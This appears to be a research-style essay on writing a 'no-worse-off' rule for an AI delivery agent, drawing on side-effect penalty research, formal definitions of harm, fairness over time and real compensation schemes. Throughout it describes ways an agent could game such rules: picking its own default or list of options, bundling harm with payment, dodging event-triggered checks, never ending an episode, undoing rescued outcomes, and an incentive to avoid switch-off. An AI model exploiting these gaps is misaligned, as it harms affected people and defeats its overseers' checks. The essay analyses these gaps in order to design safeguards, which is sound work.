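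*Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects the stronger claim that emitting and offsetting is morally the same as not emitting at all. If the claim were true, an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt by paying about $210. The journal version, *Carbon Offsetting* (2024), argues that emitting and offsetting never has quite the same net result as not emitting, and that the net result would not be all that mattered even if it did.

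Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a person can justify imposing a risk by also doing something that reduces risk by the same amount. They answer that it depends on the case. In an abstract for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), Barry describes the question as whether the actions, taken together, impose risk on the same group of people. He and Cullity distinguish sequestering, which takes as much carbon out of the air as the person put in, from forestalling, which prevents emissions that somebody else would have produced. They think sequestering often makes the emissions permissible but forestalling typically does not. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction matters this much.

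On Ana's street, a silencer that removed the vans' noise would resemble sequestering, and paying a noisy bar to close early would resemble forestalling. Under a no-worse-off rule with individual accounts, the two count the same as long as Ana ends up at 50. But the benefit must reach Ana. If the bar had been keeping only Ben awake, closing it early would not improve Ana's account.

Orri Stefansson objected to Barry and Cullity that emissions may harm different people from those the offset helps. Barry and Cullity replied, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, that an action can change who suffers harm without worsening anyone's prospects. They gave the example of a lottery in which someone shakes the bag before a ball is drawn to decide who loses. The shake may well change who loses, but it doesn't change anyone's chance of losing. They returned to this example in *Another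 Shake of the Bag*.

This seems a good defence of shaking the bag, and perhaps of some carbon offsets. It does not apply to the delivery agent, which knows that the loading bay is under Ana's window and that the money is going to Ben. Ana's prospects are clearly worse than they would have been without the deliveries. The defence would apply if the agent reshuffled a random rota of streets before anyone knew the result, since each street would keep the same chance of a noisy night. So a designer could let an agent use people's prospects to judge whether they are worse off when chance decides who is harmed, but should require the agent to pay the person harmed when it can predict who that will be.

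Elson has suggested that emitting and offsetting is not unjust if it shifts harm without increasing the total. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) replies that a delay before the offset can increase the risk, and that not emitting is in any case a defensible default. For Ana, the corresponding default is a quiet street, so an agent that moves a loss onto her needs a better justification than that the total harm is unchanged.

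In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey accepts that people who wrong others have special reasons to put it right, but thinks that other reasons can outweigh these, for instance if those they wronged are unjustly well off and the same money could save lives from malaria. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues instead that offsetting satisfies at least some duties to particular people, which gives it priority over donating to more effective charities. Berkey may be right about what a conscientious person should do, but an agent allowed to use his argument could wake Ana and give the 30 meant for her to a charity whenever it judged that the money would do more good there.

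Allowing benefits to strangers to cancel harm also raises the question of which harms can be cancelled. Alexander, in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, agrees with the philosopher Amanda Askell that people can offset carbon emissions but not the nuclear bombing of a city. If only totals matter, a large enough donation should make up for the bombing too. If some harms are too serious to offset, somebody has to draw a line, and harms just on either side of it will hardly differ. Keeping a separate account for each person does not remove this problem, since some harms cannot be compensated even when the benefits go to the person harmed, but it stops the agent from using generosity to others to justify harming Ana.

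### What separate accounts cost

Individual accounts need much more information. To pay Ana and Ben correctly, the agent must know where and how badly each of them sleeps, which they may not want to tell a delivery company. Australian employers face a milder form of this problem. The Commission may ask for workers' rosters before it approves an agreement, and Carter Newell's *Workplace Observer Issue 2* (2025) reports a Federal Court ruling that employers who set extra pay against other entitlements within a pay period must still keep the required records. For an AI system that affects many people, the computation may also be a problem. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) proposes that AI systems preserve people's control over their own futures, but lists as a limitation that evaluating this for everyone is computationally intractable.

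Separate accounts also let any one of many people stop an action. Suppose the noise affects 400 people, and for each there is a 1% chance that the agent cannot find them, agree on their loss or pay them. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent can settle with all 400 is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. Ai Group's *Enterprise Bargaining PIR Concurrent Session Paper August 2022* (2022) reports that commentators have cited the rule that no employee may be disadvantaged as one reason employers abandon enterprise agreements. Ai Group represents employers, who would benefit from a looser test, but the complaint is plausible.

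A designer can reduce these costs without going back to pooling. The agent could group people whom the action affects alike, pay everyone in the group as much as its worst-affected member loses, and top up anyone who shows that they lost more. On Ana and Ben's street, each would get 30. Ana is back at 50, Ben has 70, and the firm keeps 40 instead of 60. The extra 20 spares the agent from measuring Ben's loss separately, which is a reasonable expense when losses are similar or hard to measure. If one person in a group of 400 loses 30 and the others lose almost nothing, the agent would have to pay 12,000 for a gain of 100, and finding that one person would cost much less.

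## Choosing between a check on every step and a check on the final result

If the agent wakes Ana and later gives her the full 30, the right person has received the right amount. The agent may still have broken the no-worse-off rule if the rule applies to each action separately rather than only to the overall result.

### How each check treats the noise and the payment

A per-step check tests each action for harm and gives no credit for later repair. It compares each person's position after an action with the position they would be in if the agent had done nothing at that point:

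Wᵢ(after the action) ≥ Wᵢ(after doing nothing instead), for every party i and every action.

A net-outcome check tests only the overall result, so later benefits can cancel earlier harms. It compares where people end up with where they would have been if the agent had never acted:

Wᵢ(at the end) ≥ Wᵢ(at the end, had the agent never acted), for every party i.

The per-step check stops the agent before the first van arrives, because the noise would lower Ana to 20, while doing nothing would leave her at 50. The net-outcome check allows the noise and the payment together, because Ana ends at 50, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

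The per-step check stops protecting Ana once the harm has happened. Suppose the agent believed its vans were silent and woke her by mistake. She is now at 20, and doing nothing would leave her there, so an agent that never pays her passes every later test. If the firm counts as an affected party, the check forbids the payment, since paying leaves the firm 30 poorer than doing nothing. Exempting the firm's money from the test would allow the agent to pay but not require it to.

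Under the net-outcome check, Ana keeps her claim, because the check still compares her welfare with the 50 she would have had. Its weakness is that the agent may harm her as long as it compensates her, even in advance, so it can take back any benefit it has given her. If the firm plants trees that raise her welfare to 60, and the agent then makes noise that lowers it by 10, she is back at 50 and has no claim.

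An agent can also turn a per-step check into a net-outcome check by making its steps larger. If it treats a month of deliveries and the payment for them as one action called "run the night service", that action leaves Ana at 50 and passes the check.

### The same choice in research on side effects

Researchers faced this choice when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects. Many of their methods subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

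R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ).

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The baseline state is bₜ, d measures how far sₜ is from bₜ, and λ sets how heavily that deviation counts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
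- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The starting-state baseline holds the agent responsible for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. On Ana's street, the agent would have to make up for roadworks that left her 10 worse off. If she fitted better windows and gained 10, the agent could harm her by 10 without making up for it.

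The inaction baseline works like a net-outcome check that runs all the time, and the stepwise baseline works like a per-step check. Suppose the agent wakes Ana in January and she stays at 20 until it pays her. Let d be how far she is below the baseline, let λ be 1, and let the penalty apply once a month from January to March.

| | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays | 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 | 30 + 0 + 0 = 30 |
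| The agent pays Ana 30 in February | 30 + 0 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 0 + 0 = 30 |

With the inaction baseline, a payment of 30 saves the agent a penalty of 60. The payment does not reduce the penalty with the stepwise baseline, so an agent that maximises the firm's profit will keep the money.

The penalty also depends on whether d counts only losses, as it does in the table, or every change. Attainable utility, for example, counts both rises and falls in the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals. If d counted every change in Ana's welfare, the stepwise baseline would penalise the agent again in February for raising her from 20 to 50.

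A penalty that applies at every step can still be a net-outcome check. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a penalty based only on the change in deviation since the previous step. Ignoring time discounting, it adds 30 when the agent wakes Ana and subtracts 30 when the agent pays her, so the total over a whole run depends only on the final state. To find out which kind of check a rule contains, a reviewer can add up its penalties for a harm followed by a full repair. If they sum to zero, the agent can harm people and incur no net penalty as long as it fully repairs the harm afterward.

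### When undoing an effect is bad and when it is good

A common argument against offsetting uses an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline contains a broken vase. If the penalty treats the rescue as a deviation from that baseline, the agent keeps losing reward for as long as the vase is intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

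The stepwise baseline prevents this. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing would keep it safe, so putting it back counts as a harm.

A no-worse-off rule counts only losses, so it would not give the agent this reason to break the vase. But a net-outcome check would still permit breaking it, since the owner would have had a broken vase anyway. If a third party paid the agent for each rescue, the agent could repeatedly put the vase back on the belt and rescue it again.

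A stepwise comparison must also include delayed effects. The vase is still intact just after the agent puts it back on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one after the action and one after inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either. They note that an earlier method compared the two futures at a single later moment and so missed any effects after that moment. A delivery agent could exploit such a gap by signing a contract today for vans that will arrive after the forecast ends.

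*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the agent ought to undo what it did. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. With the stepwise baseline, the agent takes a penalty when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes that it will do nothing more. Once it is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty, and closing the door would not remove the earlier one. With the inaction baseline, the agent's results are compared with what would have happened if the door had stayed shut and the vase had survived, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

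In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version of the stepwise baseline, but this example led them in 2020 to recommend comparing with inaction from the start instead. They knew this brings back the incentive to break the rescued vase. They argued that undoing an effect is good if the effect was only a means to the task, like the open door, and bad if it was part of the task's purpose, like the rescue. To counter the incentive to break the vase, they suggested rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt.

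Lindner and colleagues thought this remedy had three problems. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm the finished task does. Many tasks have no clear finished state. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline. They also pointed out that doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when the agent is driving on a highway.

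Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares its plan with inaction over a limited period. The agent would then close the door, but would not try to reverse changes it made long ago. Reversing them may do severe harm if people have since made decisions based on them. A rule about welfare partly avoids this danger, because it does not require the agent to restore the old state of the world. If the firm built a wall years ago and Ana now depends on it for shade, the agent should pay her for whatever she lost and leave the wall alone.

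More recent work still relies on similar baselines. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says these often represent a world in which the agent takes no action. It also mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human, where the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over the decision. That would be a better standard than inaction for a car on a highway, since a human driver would keep steering. It would be a poor one for Ana if the human manager of the night deliveries did not mind waking her.

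Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, combined a stepwise penalty for side effects with a reward for helping others. Their simulated agent could smash large water vats, and sometimes a person was trapped in one. On the simplest map, the agent left about 99% of empty vats intact and rescued more than 99% of trapped people by smashing the vat. On another map, it took a longer route to avoid smashing a second, empty vat. This is some evidence that an agent can learn to cause damage only for a good reason, although the simulated world was tiny. The experiment did not test offsetting, because the agent could not repair a vat.

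### Limits on a total and limits at every moment

Designers who want a firmer guarantee than a penalty gives use constraints. In safe reinforcement learning, which studies how agents can learn by trial and error without doing too much damage, a cumulative constraint limits the total harm over a whole run, while a state-wise constraint limits the harm at each step.

A cumulative limit of 30 on harm to Ana lets the agent wake her. If repairs count as negative harm, the limit works like a net-outcome check, because paying Ana lowers the total and lets the agent harm her again. If the total can only rise, paying her doesn't lower it, but the agent can still harm her up to the limit and has no reason to repair the harm. Cumulative limits also usually apply to the average over many runs, so a limit of 10 would let the agent take 30 from Ana in one run out of three.

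A state-wise limit of 5 would forbid the noise. What the agent must do after a mistake depends on how the designer defines the cost. If the cost is the new harm done at each step, the agent can leave Ana at 20 forever, as it can under the per-step check. If the cost is the distance between Ana's welfare and 50, the agent keeps breaking the limit until it has paid her at least 25.

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues mention a constraint common in research on safe exploration, which stops an agent from taking actions that make the starting state too hard to reach again. Under this constraint, the agent must be able to repair a harm but doesn't have to repair it. A version for money would let the agent wake Ana whenever it had enough in the bank to pay her, which would protect her no better than the Kaldor test. They also consider constraints too inflexible to serve as a general safeguard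 against side effects. For example, an agent that must always be able to return to the starting state can never make an omelette, however much people want one, because it can't put the eggs back together.

### How formal definitions of harm treat a later payment

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. When both outcomes are known, the harm is

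h = max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action)),

where U is the person's utility. When the alternative outcome is uncertain, the definition averages over the possibilities. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the overall change in expected utility.

A test of overall results can miss harm, as the main example from Richens and colleagues shows. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs leave 80% alive, but half of the people killed by the second drug would have recovered without it. The second drug therefore has an expected harm of 0.1, while the first has none. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximise U − λh, which is utility minus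 harm weighted by λ, so that a benefit must be larger than a harm to justify it.

Under this definition, whether a payment cancels a harm to the same person depends on what the designer counts as one action. If the noise and the payment together are one action, Ana has 50 either way and h is 0. If the noise alone is the action and the payment has not yet arrived, h is 30.

A more general version of the definition can remove this ambiguity by counting only effects that pass along chosen causal paths. Richens and colleagues use it for a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The simple comparison shows no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. If the calculation leaves out Alice's effect on Eve, it shows that Alice harmed Bob.

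The same method can separate the effect of the noise from that of the payment. Without the noise, but with the same payment of 30, Ana would have 80 instead of 50, so the noise harmed her by 30. With the noise but no payment, she would have 20 instead of 50, so the payment benefited her by 30. The agent can therefore no longer hide the harm by calling the noise and the payment one action. The method can also be used to rebut an agent's claim that a rival firm would have woken Ana if the agent had not.

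*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. Under its definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and taking the action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would not actually have led to an even worse outcome.

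With a default of 50, the result under this definition also depends on what the outcome includes. If it includes the payment, Ana has 50, which is not below the default, so the agent has not harmed her. If it covers only her position before the payment, she has 20 when the agent could have left her at 50, so the agent has strictly harmed her. Beckers and colleagues deliberately combine everything that matters to the person into a single outcome, which suggests counting the payment. A designer who wants the stricter reading has to record Ana's position before the payment as a separate outcome.

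The list of alternatives can also change the result. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision with a stationary car. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have avoided both crashes. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. A delivery agent could make the manufacturer's argument by leaving quieter vans off its list of options.

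Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. A firm could then make night deliveries its standard procedure, and waking the whole street would not count as harm. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition is impossible to compute except in simple models, although Beckers and colleagues expect the models needed in practice to be small. Either definition would work for a case as simple as Ana's, provided that the agent does not choose its own default or list of alternatives.

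An overseer cannot fill these gaps just by watching the agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an AI system's behaviour alone is not enough to infer how it views the harm its decisions do. An agent that pays Ana may see the noise as a wrong to put right or as a routine expense. The rule therefore has to state what counts as harm and should not rely on the agent's judgement.

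### Separating permission from repair

A strict per-step check forbids too much. A surgeon's first cut fails it, because a forecast in which the surgeon then stops shows the patient with an open wound, worse off than if the surgeon had done nothing. Naiff and Goel raise this problem for any task that is dangerous to interrupt. Even a daytime delivery fails, because it blocks the pavement for a minute. A net-outcome check allows surgery and deliveries, but it also allows any harm that the agent later pays for.

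A better rule would give these two jobs to separate tests:

- **Permission.** Before an action that will make someone worse off than doing nothing, the agent needs a reason other than its plan to pay them. The reason might be that the action spares the same person a greater loss, that they have agreed to it, that there is an emergency, or that the disruption is small and within a cap on each person's total. The agent must also have no less harmful way of achieving the same thing.
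- **Repair.** If the agent's action causes a loss or sets one in motion, the agent must prevent the loss or make it good, even if it had permission to act. Doing so earns it no permission to harm anyone later.

The agent can keep track of what it owes with a running debt to each person. If hᵢ is the new harm to person i, leaving out any payment, and rᵢ is the new repair, then

debtᵢ(after) = max(0, debtᵢ(before) + hᵢ − rᵢ).

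The noise raises the debt to Ana from 0 to 30, and the payment brings it back to 0. The debt cannot fall below 0, so the agent cannot store up credit. When the firm plants trees worth 10 to Ana, the debt stays at 0, so if the firm later makes noise that costs her 10, it owes her 10.

The open door shows why prevention and payment need different treatment. If the permission test ignored everything the agent planned to do later, it would forbid opening the door, and the agent could never go shopping. The forecast should therefore include later steps that prevent the loss, such as closing the door or fitting silencers to the vans, but not steps that make up for it afterwards, such as buying a new vase or paying Ana. The agent may then open the door, but the threatened loss counts as a debt until the agent has closed the door.

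| What the agent does | Per-step check | Net-outcome check | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, since it has no good reason |
| Walks away from the door it has opened | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, since it has put the vase at risk |
| Wakes Ana for profit and then pays her 30 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, since payment is not a reason |
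| Wakes Ana by mistake and never pays her | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, since it still owes her 30 |
| Wakes Ana to bring a neighbour urgent medicine and then pays her 30 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

In the third case, the firm may not have to give up the deliveries. The agent can ask Ana whether she would accept 30, and if she agrees, her agreement justifies the noise. The separate tests prevent a fair exchange only when the agent cannot reach her or when she refuses a payment that would fully make up her loss.

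Allowing the medicine delivery raises a deeper problem, because somebody has to weigh the neighbour's health against Ana's sleep, and the rule was meant to avoid weighing one person's interests against another's. A designer could allow exceptions only for consent, a greater benefit to the same person, or minor disruption. But the agent would then have to let the neighbour go without medicine, and Tong and colleagues' agent could not smash a vat that belonged to somebody other than the person inside. It seems better to allow a short list of emergencies that people have agreed on in advance and that the agent cannot extend.

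The line between preventing a loss and paying for it is not always clear either. If the agent books Ana a hotel room for the night, the vans do not wake her, but she has to sleep away from home. The agent has an incentive to call this prevention, because it could then run the deliveries without her agreement. The rule should count the hotel as prevention only if Ana loses nothing by going, and otherwise as payment.

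## Setting the times at which harm is checked and payment is due

A running debt shows how much the agent owes Ana, but not how long the agent may take to pay. If the rule sets no deadline, the agent can carry a debt of 30 for ten years without breaking it. Harm can also be missed because of when it is checked, so that the debt is never recorded.

### Harm that comes and goes between checks

A check can measure how Ana is doing that day or count everything that has happened to her since the agent started. If it measures only how she is doing that day and always falls on the first of the month, the agent can run the vans from the 3rd to the 20th, leave her time to catch up on sleep, and she will score 50 at every check.

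Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a similar case in *Be Considerate*. An agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so nobody else can finish their work. If the agent puts the tool back when it leaves, the final state shows no harm. For agents that work at the same time, the paper therefore proposes a reward that counts what the others gain or lose at every step. This reward counts the harm, but because it is a sum, a later gain can still cancel the harm.

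*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, studies how the timing of checks affects fairness. It compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. One plan ships 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but the second seems fairer because early doses protect people sooner. Judging fairness may therefore require the whole history of decisions and not only the current state, a property the researchers call non-Markovian.

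The definitions use two functions. The first, U, gives a list of how well each person is doing after everything that has happened up to time t. The second turns such a list into a score.

- **Long-term fairness** scores only the list at the end.
- **Periodic fairness** scores the lists at regular intervals, such as every month, and combines them.
- **Anytime fairness** does the same at every step.
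- **Bounded fairness** scores the lists at chosen events, for instance after each million doses.

The designer also chooses how to combine the scores, for example by averaging them or using only the worst. Alamdari and colleagues compare people with each other, but the same scheme works for a no-worse-off rule if U records each person's position against the baseline. Suppose the noise lowers Ana's account by 5 a month for six months, and the agent pays her 30 at the end of month 24. Her account falls from 50 to 20 by month 6 and stays there until the payment.

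| When the check runs | How it combines the results | Ana's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 only | Final position | 50 | Passes |
| Months 12 and 24 | Worst position | 20 | Fails |
| Every month | Average position | 24.4 | Fails |
| Every month | Worst position | 20 | Fails |

If the last check comes before month 24, the agent can pass only if its promise to pay counts, and no later check will confirm that the money arrived. Checks tied to events are risky when the agent controls the events. If a check follows every thousandth delivery, the agent can avoid it by stopping at 999.

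Checks that depend on history require memory, which can be a problem for a learning agent. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) argues that remembering everything can become computationally infeasible over long periods, and proposes weighting older allocations less. Applied to unpaid harm, this would let the agent wait until its debts faded, though it may be reasonable for sharing out taxis or aid. If the recorded debt shrank by 5% a month, Ana's 30 would be about 8.8 after two years. A running debt needs only one stored number per person, so there is little reason to let it fade.

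### An episode that never ends

The agent in *Be Considerate* gets its end-of-task reward for other people's welfare only when it reaches a terminal state, which it cannot leave and where it earns nothing more. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noticed that this can give the agent a reason never to finish. If the others' future looks bad enough to make the reward negative, the agent can delay or avoid the penalty by not finishing the task.

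Their Proposition 1 gives conditions under which this does not happen. The best policy is certain to end if the agent does not discount future rewards, its own reward is negative at every step, and at least one policy is certain to end. A policy with any chance of running forever accumulates negative rewards without limit, so its expected value from some state is minus infinity. A policy that is certain to end has a finite value, which is better.

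The delivery agent does not meet these conditions, because the night deliveries earn money. If the designer scores Ana's loss as −30 when the service closes, the agent has one more reason to keep the service open. Even an agent whose score is negative at every step may prefer to continue if it discounts the future. Suppose each step scores −1 and the agent values the next step at 99% of the current one. Running forever then scores −100 in total, so the agent does better by never stopping if the final penalty is more than 100.

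Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this incentive among the limitations of their work and add that real-world agents do not usually finish one after another. They think a household robot that works while the residents are out comes reasonably close to that pattern. A delivery service does not, so its checks should happen on scheduled dates rather than when the agent finishes.

### What the agent owes after two years

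A payment of 30 at month 24 is too small even though the losses add up to 30. Ana has gone without the money while the firm has had the use of it. If each loss of 5 falls at the end of a month and interest is 1% a month, the agent owes

5 × (1.01²³ + 1.01²² + … + 1.01¹⁸) ≈ 36.8.

A check that compares 30 with 30 therefore passes an underpayment of 6.8. If the agent had paid at the end of month 6, it would have owed about 30.8, and 29.0 would have been enough before the first van arrived.

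The interest rate has to be high enough that the firm can't profit from waiting. If the firm can earn 2% a month on the 30.8 it owes at month 6, it has about 43.9 by month 24, and it keeps 7.1 after paying Ana in full with 1% monthly interest. The British state-owned savings provider NS&I is a useful model. It failed to return some deceased customers' savings to their estates, and IBTimes UK's *NS&I Owes 30,300 Families £181.9M After Error* (2026) reports that it is adding the higher of the interest accrued since the error and the Bank of England's base rate plus one percentage point. For the delivery agent, the rate should be at least as high as both what the delay costs Ana and what the firm earns from it.

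Discounting, which is interest in reverse, gives the agent another way to underpay. At 1% a month, a harm of 30 that will happen in ten years counts as about 9.1 today. This is fair if the agent sets aside 9.1 for Ana now and the money grows to 30 by the time she needs it, but the agent underpays if it records the harm as 9.1 and pays her 9.1 in ten years. Anyone comparing a harm with its payment must first convert both to the same date at the same rate. Even then, the fact that money earns interest doesn't mean that a sleepless night in ten years matters less to Ana than one tonight.

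### How American trustees charge for the wait

The interim loss is what a harmed party goes without between the harm and its repair. United States law requires compensation for it when an oil spill or a ship's grounding damages a public natural resource. Officials called trustees make the claim on the public's behalf. *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995, last revised 2006), by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, explains that the claim covers the cost of restoring the resource, compensation for the interim loss, and the reasonable cost of the assessment. The baseline is the condition the resource would have been in without the incident. If the resource will never fully recover, the interim loss continues forever.

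Habitat equivalency analysis pays for the interim loss in new habitat. According to *Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analysis 30 Years*, American damage assessments nearly always use this method or a close relative, resource equivalency analysis. The trustees look for a project whose discounted benefits equal the discounted losses. In simpler notation than NOAA's, the size of the project is

P = J × (V_injured / V_new) × (Σ dₜlₜ) / (Σ dₜgₜ), with dₜ = 1 / (1 + r)ᵗ.

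J is the number of injured acres. In year t after the injury, an injured acre loses a share lₜ of its normal services, and an acre of the project adds a share gₜ. The two V terms are the values of a year of services from an acre of each habitat, and r is the discount rate.

NOAA illustrates the formula with a hypothetical spill that covers 20 acres of marsh in 2000 and halves its services, such as food and shelter for animals. Replanting lets the marsh recover steadily from 2002 until the end of 2009. Losses are measured in service-acre-years, each equal to a year of full services from one acre. They total 60, or 55.106 after discounting at 3% a year. The compensating project is a nearby marsh that starts at 25% of normal services and rises to 100%. Each acre of it adds 21.015 discounted service-acre-years over its life. Dividing 55.106 by 21.015 gives the 2.62 acres that the polluter owes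 in addition to replanting the original 20.

Most of this credit, 18.061 of the 21.015 units per acre, comes after 2011, because NOAA assumes that the improved marsh will last forever. If its benefits stopped at the end of 2011, the polluter would owe about 18.7 acres. The discount rate matters nearly as much. At 1% instead of 3%, the debt falls to about 0.8 acres, since a low rate gives great weight to benefits that go on forever. An agent that chose its own rate could discount its later harms at a high rate and its later benefits at a low one, so the designer should fix the rate before the agent proposes any repair.

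The method is also less exact than its decimals make it look. It requires a single measure that captures what both habitats provide, and changes small enough not to alter the value of a unit. NOAA gives salmon as a case that fails the second requirement, because one more fish is worth much more after a failed harvest. NOAA also advises trustees to consider who loses from the injury and who gains from the project. Someone who fished the marsh in 2000 may get little from its replacement in 2050, so a rule that keeps a separate account for each person could not treat the public as one party, as this method does. But the method does require compensation for the wait itself, which a simple comparison of 30 with 30 leaves out.

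### Victims who die and payers who disappear

Interest cannot help Ana if she dies before the money comes. This has happened to victims of the United Kingdom's infected blood scandal. The Jewish Chronicle's *Infected blood campaigner reveals his fight…* (2026) reports that contaminated blood and blood products infected more than 30,000 people with HIV and hepatitis C between the 1970s and the early 1990s, and that more than 3,000 have died as a result. A year after a public inquiry published its main report in 2024, the campaign group Tainted Blood estimated that at least 100 people had died waiting for compensation since the report's publication, according to Newswav's *Failures in compensation scheme for infected blood laid bare in report*.

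The Infected Blood Compensation Authority (IBCA, 2026) says that by 25 August 2026 it had asked 6,321 people to start a claim, 5,785 had started and 3,512 had received payments. These payments totalled just over £2.25 billion, an average of about £640,000 each. Many others are still waiting. IBCA's *Registration and compensation progress update* (2026) counts 20,487 registrations of intent to claim since October 2025.

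The scheme also covers partners, parents, children, siblings and unpaid carers of infected people. If one of them dies between 21 May 2024 and 31 March 2031, their estate can claim. IBCA says this follows the inquiry's recommendation that a death before payment should not cancel compensation. A no-worse-off rule should also require payment to the estate, because otherwise the agent saves money whenever a claimant dies. But paying Ana's estate does not bring Ana back to 50, so the agent should record the debt as paid and the harm to her as never repaired.

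British asbestos compensation shows how large the saving from a death can be. *Families of workers who died before claiming asbestos compensation now get full award* (ABC Money, 2026) reports that under one scheme, a dependant of a 60-year-old who died before claiming used to get £24,526, and that the figure is £56,656 for new claims from 31 October 2026. Even if the government never stalled a claim, it would be dangerous to give the old tariff to an agent told to keep costs down, because the agent would save £32,130 each time such a worker died before claiming.

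The workers could not claim damages from their employers, often because the employers no longer existed, so public schemes make these payments. The delivery firm might disappear too. If it has a 10% chance of failing before month 24, its promise of 36.8 is worth about 33.1 on average. Raising the promise to 40.9 would bring the average back to 36.8, but Ana would still get nothing if the firm failed. She is protected only by money that the firm has already paid or locked away in a bond.

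### Whether a later benefit makes up for earlier suffering

Suppose the firm survives, Ana lives and the agent pays the full 36.8. She has still been worse off for two years. Whether the payment makes up for those years depends partly on whether only her life as a whole matters, or also how she fares at each time.

The whole-life view is appealing. People sit through painful dentistry to keep their teeth healthy, and this seems reasonable because the same person suffers and benefits. Individual accounts are based on the same reasoning.

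The philosopher Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in work on equality that began in the late 1980s. He imagined a feudal society in which nobles and peasants change places every ten years. Their whole lives may be equally good, but at any given time some people live much worse than others, and McKerlie thought this inequality still mattered. In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin distinguished three ways to compare people: by their complete lives, by their situations at the same time, and by how they fare at the same stage of life, such as old age.

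McKerlie and Temkin wrote about equality between people, not about what someone who causes harm owes, so their arguments do not show that paying Ana fails. McKerlie also defended giving priority to people who are badly off at a particular time, even if their lives go well overall. That view is more relevant to Ana's case, because if her misery in March gives others a reason to relieve it then, a cheque two years later comes too late.

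A concern for each separate time would be absurd on its own, since it would count against dentistry and saving for retirement. McKerlie's view is more plausible as one consideration among several. Alamdari and colleagues define fairness measures that can express either side of the dispute. One adds up how far a person is above or below the average at each time, so that good treatment later balances bad treatment earlier. Another counts only the worst moment, and they call it "Rawlsian with respect to time" after the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off.

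Ana may choose a bad month now for a better one later, but it is harder to justify an agent making that choice for her when its reason is that late payment is convenient for the firm. The whole-life view seems acceptable for small, short losses that the agent soon repairs. For large or long losses, the agent's rule should also limit how much worse off she can be at any time.

### Choosing the dates and the floor

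To make late payment expensive, the designer can add interest to the running debt. If i is the monthly interest rate, then

debt(after) = max(0, (1 + i) × debt(before) + new harm − new repair).

With this formula, the payment of 30 at month 24 leaves 6.8 unpaid, and this debt keeps growing. The rule still needs a deadline, because a profitable firm may be willing to owe money indefinitely. If the agent had to pay at the end of each month, Ana would never be more than 5 below the baseline.

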